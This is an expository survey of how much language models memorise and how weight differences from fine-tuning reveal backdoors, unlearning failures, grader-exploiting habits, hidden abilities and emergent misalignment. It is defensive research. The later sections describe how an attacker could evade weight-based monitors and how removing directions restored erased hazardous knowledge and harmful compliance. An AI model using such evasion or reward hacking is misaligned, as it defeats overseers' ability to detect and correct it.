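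A model's predictions show how much of this information it has learned. Before training, it has a 1 in 200 chance of guessing a birth city correctly. If it later gives the right city a probability of 50%, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has learned 6.6 of the original 7.6 bits. Adding up the bits learned over all the facts and dividing by the number of parameters gives the bits per parameter.

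GPT-2-style models of many shapes and sizes levelled off at about 2 bits of stored knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and reached about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

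Even models with no MLP layers came close to 2 bits per parameter. MLP layers seem to supply most facts in ordinary models, but attention layers can evidently store them when there are no MLP layers. The quality of the training text affected capacity more than removing the MLP layers did. With seven useless tokens for every useful one, the capacity for useful facts fell twentyfold when each fact appeared 100 times in training. Starting every useful text with a special marker reduced the drop to a factor of two.

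Rounding each trained weight to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values, did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) instead used coarse weights from the start of training, allowing most weights only three values. A model with 25 million parameters trained this way had 9% of an ordinary model's capacity, but its perplexity was only 1.58 times as high. It had stored much more earlier in training and then lost it. A different learning-rate schedule raised the final capacity 2.7 times, so the low figure was partly due to the original schedule.

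### What happens when a model is full

A model that correctly adds two numbers may never have seen that sum, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it memorised anything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by comparing the model with a reference model that knows the general patterns. For a text $x$,

$$\text{memorised bits} = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)},$$

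or zero if the reference model gives $x$ the higher probability. If the reference gives a sentence a one in a million chance and the model gives it one in a thousand, the model has memorised about 10 bits.

The team also trained models on random strings, so that there were no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters memorised small collections completely. As the collections grew, the amount memorised levelled off at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision did not add storage.

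At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its file takes up 16 gigabytes if each weight is stored in 16 bits. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, or about 520 tokens for each bit of capacity. The model can therefore hold only a tiny share of its training text word for word. This estimate is rough because it applies a result from small models to one at least 400 times larger.

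Morris and colleagues also trained models on increasingly large collections of web text. Predictions on new text got worse as a collection approached the model's capacity, then improved quickly once it exceeded that capacity. One theory is that a model with no room for separate examples has to store what the examples share. On the largest collections, models completed training texts about as often as texts they had never seen, so general patterns explain those successes. The team had removed duplicates, though, so the result may not apply to text that is repeated in ordinary training data, such as a famous quotation that appears thousands of times.

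### Why the estimates differ

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits measure different things. The first counts only names and details, in sentences whose wording keeps changing, so the model also has to use weights to handle the sentences. The second counts every token of a fixed string. Both are lower limits, because better training might fit in more.

Estimates differ on other tasks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers to memorise random labels and measured 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2.0 bits per adapter parameter on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

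Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, appear to find a far higher capacity. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts perfectly, and found that its width grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities, with only 4,617 parameters in the attention and MLP layers combined.

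Those layers can't hold all the facts. Choosing one of 16,640 answers takes 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits, or 152 for each of the layers' 4,617 parameters, which is more than an ordinary weight has. The rest must be in the embedding table, which has a row of 19 numbers for every entity and about 316,000 parameters in all. The facts average 2.2 bits per parameter across the whole model, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. When Basareh and colleagues cut the number of entities from 9,216 to 144 but kept the number of facts at 9,216, the table shrank and the width had to rise from 6 to 46.

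| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in varied sentences | About 2 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.5–3.6 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, one token per entity | 2.0–2.2 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | 0.8 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | Random strings, in an adapter | At least 2.0 |

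*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of closed models from the facts they store. Such estimates need wide error margins because a model's capacity depends heavily on its data and training.

### A matrix as a memory

A simple theory explains why storage grows with the number of parameters. In 1972 Kohonen described a memory built by adding up rank-one matrices, one for each pair to be stored:

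$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i v_i^\top, \qquad W v_j = u_j\,(v_j \cdot v_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} u_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

Each $v_i$ is a key, and $u_i$ is its answer. When we look up $v_j$, the first term is the right answer and the rest is noise from other keys that overlap with $v_j$.

Suppose the key for the Space Needle is $(1,0)$ and the key for the Eiffel Tower is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The answer "Seattle" is $(1,0)$ and "Paris" is $(0,1)$. The matrix storing both facts has rows $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Looking up the Space Needle gives $(1, 0.6)$, so Seattle scores higher than Paris and the answer is correct. Adding the Louvre, with key $(0.8,-0.6)$ and answer "Paris", changes the second row to $(1.4, 0.2)$. Looking up the Space Needle now gives $(1, 1.4)$, so the matrix wrongly returns Paris.

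Perpendicular keys would produce no noise, but a matrix with $d$ columns has room for only $d$ of them. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random keys, which overlap slightly, the number of stored pairs can grow almost in proportion to $d^2$, the number of parameters in a square matrix. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's result for models without MLP layers.

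Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact limit for large matrices with random keys and answers. Their informal argument is short. The right answer scores about 1. Each wrong answer gets a random score of typical size $\sqrt{n}/d$, and the largest of $n$ such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times as big. Recall starts to fail when the largest wrong score reaches 1, which happens at

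$$d^2 = 2\,n \ln n .$$

Some matrix gets every answer right when $d^2$ is above this value, but none does when it is below. Kohonen's plain sum is less efficient, and their proof only guarantees that it works for about a quarter as many pairs.

With $d = 1000$, the formula gives roughly 46,000 pairs, compared with 1,000 for perpendicular keys. It also gives a capacity in bits. Choosing one of $n$ answers takes $\log_2 n$ bits, so at the limit the matrix stores

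$$\frac{n \log_2 n}{2\,n \ln n} = \frac{1}{2 \ln 2} \approx 0.72$$

bits per parameter, whatever its size. Trained language models do better, perhaps because training can adjust the keys and answers as well as the matrix.

The storage limit depends on what counts as recall. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) puts it at only about $d$ pairs, because it requires an accurate output vector. Barnfield and colleagues require only that the right answer score highest.

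In a matrix this full, each entry is the sum of thousands of small contributions, so no entry belongs to a single fact.

### Directions that few texts use

Memorised text might occupy different directions from general skills, even in the same matrix. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at Goodfire used the curvature of the loss to look for such directions in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025). Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in some direction. Near a minimum, moving a small distance $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, where $h$ is the curvature.

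A single memorised passage tends to have high curvature, because a slight change to the weights can spoil an exact recitation. But each passage depends on its own directions, so averaging over many texts leaves those directions with much lower curvature than directions that many texts share. For example, a direction with a curvature of 100 on one text in 10,000 and zero on the rest would average 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text would average 1.

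Calculating every curvature is impractical, because a matrix with a million weights has a trillion pairs of weights to consider. The team used an approximation called K-FAC:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each position they recorded the activations $a$ entering a matrix and the gradients $g$ of the loss at its output.
2. They averaged $aa^\top$ and $gg^\top$ over the text and found the eigenvectors of both averages.
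3. They rewrote the weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which reads one eigenvector $v_j$ of the activations and writes one eigenvector $u_i$ of the gradients. The curvature of a piece is roughly the product of the two eigenvalues.
4. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up a chosen share of the total, and deleted the rest.

If the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 for the gradients and 5 and 1 for the activations, the four pieces have curvatures of 50, 10, 5 and 1. The first makes up 76% of the total, so a threshold of 60% would keep only that piece. Unlike SVD, this method ranks pieces by how much the model's performance on typical text depends on them.

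### Recitation goes, and some arithmetic goes with it

The cleanest test used an image classifier, because the team could control what it memorised. They gave 10% of the training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. Before the edit, the network gave 81.6% of those images their random label and 10.5% their true one. After the edit, it gave 3.5% their random label and 66.5% their true one. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

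The team then edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. They tested it on passages that it had been able to continue word for word, and on standard benchmarks:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting training text | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 |
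| Trivia with a source to read | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 56.4 | 60.8 |
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

Another method, which learns from examples of text to forget, left 60.0% of the quotations intact. Cutting the weakest components of an SVD left only 17.5%, almost as few as the curvature method. The curvature method had a larger advantage in a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, where it left 27.7% of the quotations and SVD left 39.6%. The curvature edit also made the larger model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

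Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. This fits the theory, because common facts appear in many texts, so the directions they use have a higher average curvature.

The arithmetic errors are harder to explain. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but gave $20 + 80 + 160$ as 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised many sums, or exact calculation may depend on easily disrupted weights that the model uses for few texts. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which. In the second case, low curvature would show that the weights were rarely used, whether or not they stored memories.

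The gains in logic are weak evidence that removing memories improves reasoning. Across 27 reasoning tasks, average accuracy fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. In Merullo and colleagues' example of better Boolean reasoning, the edited model groups the expression wrongly and then evaluates one part wrongly, but the two mistakes happen to produce the right answer. The researchers warn that the deleted memories could return with further training.

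### Why larger models learn rarer things

When a model doesn't have the capacity to learn everything, common material has an advantage. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, prove this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks at once. Each task needs several features, and a feature's utility is the task's frequency multiplied by how much the feature contributes to it. A model with width $N$ does best by learning the $N$ features with the highest utility.

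Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each contribute $1, \tfrac14, \tfrac19, \tfrac1{16}, \tfrac1{25}$ and so on. Multiplying by these frequencies gives the common task's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038, and the rare task's first feature a utility of 0.05. A model of width 4 therefore learns only the common task, while one of width 5 starts to learn the rare one. The narrower model could have learned the rare task if trained on it alone, but not from this mixture.

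Training adds a second obstacle, because updates from common tasks overwrite the little that a small model learns each time the rare task comes up. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presenting it in a single batch, keeping its overall frequency unchanged. Narrow models forgot nearly everything before the next batch containing the task, while wide models built on what they had kept.

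The team then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, modular addition and comparing tokens by a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when they were rare, and they also did well on pairs left out of training, so they had learned the rule. In the model with 20 million parameters, updates from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction that mattered for the comparison task. Their average similarity to that direction was 0.10, with wide variation, compared with almost exactly zero in the model with 1 billion parameters.

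This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results for facts seen only 100 times and for text mixed with junk. It also complicates the idea that memory and skill compete. Huang and colleagues suggest that remembering individual examples for longer lets a large model find the rule behind them. They don't claim to explain all the benefits of size, and note that showing a model more examples of a rare task may take fewer resources than making the model bigger.

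### Are knowledge and skill separable?

Memorised text and skill are partly separable in the weights. Merullo and colleagues removed most recitation while leaving much of the model's reasoning intact, which would be impossible if both depended equally on the same directions. But their edit also damaged arithmetic, usually considered a skill, and spared common facts, which are knowledge. The weights seem to be divided more by how many inputs use a direction than by whether it serves knowledge or reasoning.

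Looped transformers run the same layers several times. According to studies reviewed in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), the extra passes don't raise the number of bits stored per parameter, and they help reasoning more than memory. A model therefore needs more weights to store more facts, but it can improve at some reasoning mainly by running more steps.

*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) makes a bolder claim. It finds that the weight changes from fine-tuning on facts and from reinforcement learning on skills are nearly perpendicular, and argues that they therefore don't interfere. This is weak evidence, because two random matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 are nearly perpendicular too, with a typical cosine of about 0.0002. Perpendicular changes can also affect the same output. For example,

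$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

are perpendicular, but both turn the input $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$. The argument assumes that activations vary about equally in every direction, and in real models they don't.

Developers can build in a cleaner division between memorised knowledge and skill. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) combines a small model for common knowledge and reasoning with a large bank of extra parameters for rare knowledge. The model fetches only the parameters relevant to each text. Training a 160-million-parameter model with a 4.6-billion-parameter bank took less than 1.7 times as much computation as training the small model alone.

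## What does the difference between two sets of weights reveal?

People often need to know how a model has changed rather than everything it has learned. Developers adapt existing models by fine-tuning them, or training them further on a smaller set of examples. Thousands of fine-tuned models are free to download, usually without the fine-tuning examples. If the original model is also available, an analyst can subtract its weights from the new ones and study only the difference.

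### What subtraction isolates

Suppose fine-tuning turns the second matrix below into the first:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have rank two, but their difference has rank one. The difference reads the direction $(0,1)$ and writes $(2,1)$, so the layer has learned one new response to its second input. Subtracting the matrices makes sense because a fine-tuned model normally keeps its neurons in the original order.

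Ilharco and colleagues popularised the use of weight differences in *Editing models with task arithmetic* (2022). They subtracted a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task, and called the result a task vector. They showed that adding this vector to the original model improves its performance on the task. Researchers can also combine several task vectors, or subtract one to weaken a behaviour.

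Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, give a simple reason why a difference might have low rank. Imagine that a layer receives the same input $v$ at every step of fine-tuning. Each step changes the matrix by a multiple of $g_t v^\top$, where $g_t$ is the gradient at the layer's output. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the total change is

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_T)\,v^\top ,$$

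which has rank one however long the training lasts. Real fine-tuning uses many different inputs, but a backdoor's trigger may produce nearly the same activations each time. A LoRA adapter has low rank by design.

The difference between two sets of weights can have high rank even when most parameters stay the same. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Ignoring tiny changes, reinforcement learning changed between 4.0% and 31.5% of the parameters. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, changed 85–94%. Yet the differences from reinforcement learning had over 99% of the maximum rank in the four models where they measured it. A few changed entries can produce a high rank.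 For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has full rank, although only 0.1% of its entries are non-zero.

A high-rank matrix can still have a few dominant directions, because rank counts every direction, however weak. A matrix with singular values of 10 and 0.01 has rank two, but nearly all of its effect comes from one direction.

### Watching the strongest directions

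Zhong and Raghunathan use those dominant directions to monitor a fine-tuned model for behaviour that nobody has described in advance:

1. They subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's in two matrices per layer, the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix. Both write to the residual stream.
2. They apply SVD to each difference and keep the 20 strongest write directions, which gives 40 per layer.
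3. They run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations at any token, where 1 again means identical directions.
4. They flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

Suppose the similarity between a model's activations and one direction stays between −0.08 and 0.11 over thousands of conversations. If a new prompt gives 0.35, it has activated a part of the fine-tuning that ordinary text doesn't. The directions come from the weights alone, but monitoring requires activations, so the method can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

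If ordinary conversations come from one unchanging source, the newest of $n$ is equally likely to have any rank among them on any one direction. It therefore has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about $2t/n$, which is about 4.6% for 1,160 directions after 50,000 conversations. The measured rates were much lower, partly because related directions tend to give alarms on the same conversations.

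The backdoored models comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Five came from LoRA fine-tuning, each with a different kind of trigger, and five from reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. Zhong and Raghunathan also fully fine-tuned nine models themselves and tested each at five points in training. Three further models had supposedly forgotten a topic. The latest version of the paper gives these results, with false positives measured on ordinary conversations:

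| Models | Flagged from the prompt alone (%) | Flagged by the end of the reply (%) | False positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four kinds of trigger | 97–100 | 100 | 0.2–0.4 |
| LoRA backdoor with several alternative triggers | 27.3 | 66.7 | 0.2 |
| Fully fine-tuned backdoors | 93–100 | 93–100 | 0.6 |
| Backdoors from poisoned feedback | 99.7 | 99.8 | 0.7 |
| Erased topic: Harry Potter | 86.0 | 91.0 | 1.8 |
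| Erased topic: hazardous biology and hacking | 34.2 | 36.2 | 0.7 |
| Erased topic: harmful content | 89.2 | 95.4 | 0.9 |

These results are excellent for most of the backdoors. On the five models with poisoned feedback, a black-box method called BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts at a false-positive rate of 2%. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. In one of these models, it separated triggered prompts when the data included 313 of them but failed when the data included 10. A direction taken from the weight difference separated them without any examples.

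Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result for one LoRA model to its trigger words, which were common in the ordinary conversations and so would have widened the normal ranges. This explains only part of the weak result. When they trained a similar model with unusual trigger words, the share flagged from the prompt rose to 52.5%, but the share flagged by the end of the reply reached only 69.7%.

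An earlier version of the paper gave average detection rates of 56–99% for the fully fine-tuned models. Those models were incoherent because their training data was poor, and detection improved after the team retrained them on better data. The method's success therefore depends partly on how an attacker trains the backdoor.

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, a million conversations would produce 5,000 false alarms to sort through, perhaps to catch a handful of real ones. Someone also has to investigate a trigger's first alarm promptly, because the widened range may let the same trigger through next time.

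### Erased topics that came back

The strongest directions can also show whether a model has really forgotten something. Developers sometimes train a model to unlearn dangerous knowledge, but this may only stop the model from using it. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this by removing selected directions from the activations as the model ran. If $a$ is the activation and $u$ is a direction of length one, the new activation is

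$$a' = a - (a \cdot u)\,u .$$

The model that had unlearned hazardous biology recovered 76.9% of its original score on a test of that subject and 38.6% on a test of hacking. Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. The model trained to forget Harry Potter resisted this treatment best, perhaps because its training had changed the stored facts more deeply.

The same technique can help an attacker. Combined with a short addition to the prompt, it raised a protected model's rate of answering harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1%. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge the risk, which applies to any model whose original and protected versions are both public.

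They also used the directions to look for unknown effects of fine-tuning in the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, collected those that scored highest and lowest on each direction, and had a language model summarise what those conversations had in common. Twenty-six of Qwen's directions involved emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a test on 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

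However, the directions do not reflect everything in the training data. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the OLMo examples the team sampled, but none of OLMo's directions had a political label.

### Screening adapters without running them

A website that hosts thousands of adapters may want to screen them for backdoors before anyone runs them. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculate five statistics for the change to each of a layer's four attention matrices. These are the largest singular value, its share of the total, the overall size of the change, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how many extreme entries the change contains.

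The idea is that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response should concentrate the change in the weights in one direction. For example, the largest singular value of the change makes up 80% of the total if the values are 8, 1 and 1, but only 40% if they are 4, 3 and 3.

The team trained a simple classifier on the 20 numbers from each of 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It made no mistakes on any of three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters. But the backdoors in the test used the same two kinds of trigger as those in training, and the attacker made no attempt to avoid detection. Catching all 50 backdoored adapters is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. The most informative statistic differed between model families, so there may be no universal signature of a backdoor. A positive result also doesn't show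 what the backdoor does.

### Training a model to describe its own change

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) train a single LoRA adapter that they can attach to many fine-tuned versions of the same model. When asked, a fine-tuned model with the adapter attached should describe in words what its fine-tuning changed.

They first made 4,760 fine-tuned models, each with a different hidden topic, such as basketball. Another language model wrote the training answers, responding to 270 questions as a fan of the topic. Each fine-tuned model learned to give such answers only when the prompt contained a particular three-digit code, and to behave like the original model otherwise. Because they had chosen the topics, they knew the right description for every model.

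They then trained the adapter $A$ on 4,660 of these models by minimising

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{M_i \oplus A}\,(y_i \mid q),$$

where $q$ is the question "What topic were you trained on?", $y_i$ is the right answer for model $M_i$, and $M_i \oplus A$ is that model with the adapter attached. The loss is low if the same adapter makes every model give its own topic.

A language model scored answers from the 100 models left out of training from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. When asked the same direct question, versions of Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it, while versions of Gemma3-4B averaged 4.82 and 1.12. Asking the Qwen models 20 ordinary questions without the adapter and having another model guess the topic raised the score only to 1.38. An AI agent that could send up to 100 messages to both the original and the fine-tuned model also did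 poorly. The adapter scored almost as well on models that used an invisible character as the trigger, although it had been trained only on number codes.

In a second test, the team trained each model on 100 invented news stories that expanded on one headline without stating it. A new adapter recovered the headlines with average scores of 4.22 for Qwen and 4.56 for Gemma. So this approach can also summarise information spread over many fine-tuning examples.

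The adapters failed on kinds of change they hadn't learned to describe. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on Qwen models trained on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on Qwen models with hidden topics. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. These recovered no codes across 100 test models for each of five base models, as we would expect from guessing.

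They suggest that finding a trigger may be inherently harder than finding the behaviour it sets off. For example, a program might print "yes" only when its input matches a scrambled password. Anyone reading the code can see that it sometimes prints "yes", but may have no practical way to work out the password. An auditor could therefore use an adapter to discover a hidden behaviour without learning how to set it off.

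Nobody knows exactly how these adapters work, and Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapters decode the weight change itself or the activations it produces. Either way, researchers still have to check the model's output.

### From planted behaviours to side effects

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, made the method work on a wider range of changes by using a model with 70 billion parameters and more varied training. They built nearly 700 fine-tuned models with eight kinds of planted behaviour and added a second stage of training that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. They consider the larger model the most important improvement.

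On AuditBench, the earlier benchmark of hidden behaviours, an AI agent using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next-best tool. The original AuditBench study reported 58.0% for its best tool, so the adapter's lead may be smaller than it looks. The result is still impressive because the adapter was not trained on models like these.

The adapter was worse at explaining why a model behaved as it did. One test model had learned 52 habits that exploit flaws in an automatic grader. Its answers described 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without, but never mentioned that the habits all served to raise its score.

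False reports of behaviour remain a serious problem. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models trained to hide their abilities, and 33.0% of the replies described hiding abilities, compared with 15.8% of replies from similar models without that training. When they applied the adapter to the original model, it often reported behaviours from the adapter's training examples.

All these tests used behaviours that researchers had planted, but fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 adapters that people had published for other purposes. They measured how willingly each model answered 1,523 harmful prompts before and after fine-tuning, then trained adapters to report whether the model had become safer, riskier or neither.

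The next table shows how often the reports were right for fine-tuned models that weren't used in training. The improved adapter receives the original layer's output and the change from fine-tuning as separate inputs:

| Base model and type of harm | Always giving the commonest answer (%) | Ordinary adapter (%) | Improved adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar | 64.6 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
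| Gemma3-12B, familiar | 53.7 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, new | 48.4 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma3-12B, new | 51.0 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

For new types of harm, the ordinary adapter did worse than always giving the same answer, and the improved one was clearly better only on Qwen. Reports written with an adapter were more useful than those written without one, but on the simple three-way question, a small classifier trained on the model's activations was often about as accurate. Self-description is therefore much less reliable for ordinary side effects than for the distinct behaviours researchers plant.

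### Subtracting two opposed models

An analyst who already knows which trait to look for can compare two fine-tuned models with each other. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* does this for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The team has a model answer simple questions under an instruction to be sycophantic, then under the opposite instruction. They remove the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of answers. If $\theta_0$ is the original model and $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ are the two copies, the direction for the trait is

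$$w = (\theta_+ - \theta_0) - (\theta_- - \theta_0) = \theta_+ - \theta_- .$$

Taking the difference between two copies of a model fine-tuned in opposite directions removes the changes they share. Suppose increasing one weight makes answers shorter and increasing another makes them more sycophantic. If fine-tuning changes these weights by $(3,2)$ in one copy and by $(3,-2)$ in the other, the difference is $(0,4)$, which contains only the change in sycophancy. Adding a multiple of this difference, $w$, to a model's weights should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it.

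The usual alternative to weight steering is activation steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs. On questions unlike the training examples, weight steering was better at changing the content of sycophantic answers as well as their tone. When the team steered towards unethical behaviour, activation steering more often produced reasoning that contradicted the final answer. In another test, they fine-tuned a model to answer every maths question and then tried to make it refuse harmful requests phrased as maths problems. Weight steering worked, but activation steering based on the same examples of refusal did not.

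These results don't show that weights are generally better than activations for steering, because the main comparison used only one form of activation steering and the team checked for side effects mainly with multiple-choice questions. In an informal replication posted as a comment, a reader found that weight steering did better than a carefully written prompt but worse than eight methods that act on activations.

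The same directions may also help detect an unwanted trait during training. Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes misbehave much more widely, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team compared a direction for "evil" behaviour with the weight changes from this kind of training and from harmless training. Apart from a few outliers, the changes from the harmful training were more similar to the "evil" direction. The team didn't need to find a prompt that made the model misbehave.

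But the measurement is only one number, so while it might give a developer reason to look more closely at a training run, it wouldn't show what went wrong or which examples caused it. The team calls the evidence preliminary and warns that the measurement may detect only the obvious kinds of misbehaviour used to build the direction. It would also miss harmful plans that a model works out by reasoning if training hasn't shifted the model's general character.

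### Changes too weak or too spread out to notice

Nearly all these methods need either the original weights or a separate adapter. Outside auditors often have neither, and some developers publish only the finished model. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to a model's full weights instead of a weight difference, it worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

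Subtraction also removes anything the two models have in common, so the difference won't show a hidden behaviour that the original model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested a related problem by planting a behaviour in the original model before they trained the adapter. Only 8–10% of the models' replies then described the behaviour, compared with 22–26% when the team planted it afterwards.

SVD ranks directions by strength, not by how dangerous they are, so keeping only the strongest can miss a weak but dangerous change. In the model where Zhong and Raghunathan compared methods in detail, the direction that separated triggered prompts was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix. They found it because they kept the top 20, but more extensive ordinary fine-tuning might have pushed it below the cut-off.

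Spreading a change over many directions has a similar effect. One piece of strength 10 has the same overall size as 100 perpendicular pieces of strength 1, because the squares add up to 100 in both cases. If ordinary fine-tuning has also added 20 pieces of strength 3, the top 20 will include the single strong piece but none of the 100 weak ones. A general change in a model's judgement or goals might look more like the 100 weak pieces, whereas most of the backdoors in these tests link a distinctive trigger to one kind of response.

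Mukherjee and colleagues measured a high rank after reinforcement learning, which makes this concern realistic but doesn't confirm it. Yet Zhong and Raghunathan's method caught nearly every triggered prompt in the five models trained on poisoned feedback, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

An attacker who knows the method could hide a change. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that reordering the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions would make direct subtraction meaningless without changing what the model does. An analyst would notice that the difference was suspiciously large and could try to undo the reordering. A backdoor trained to stay weak and spread out would be harder to notice, and none of these studies tested one.
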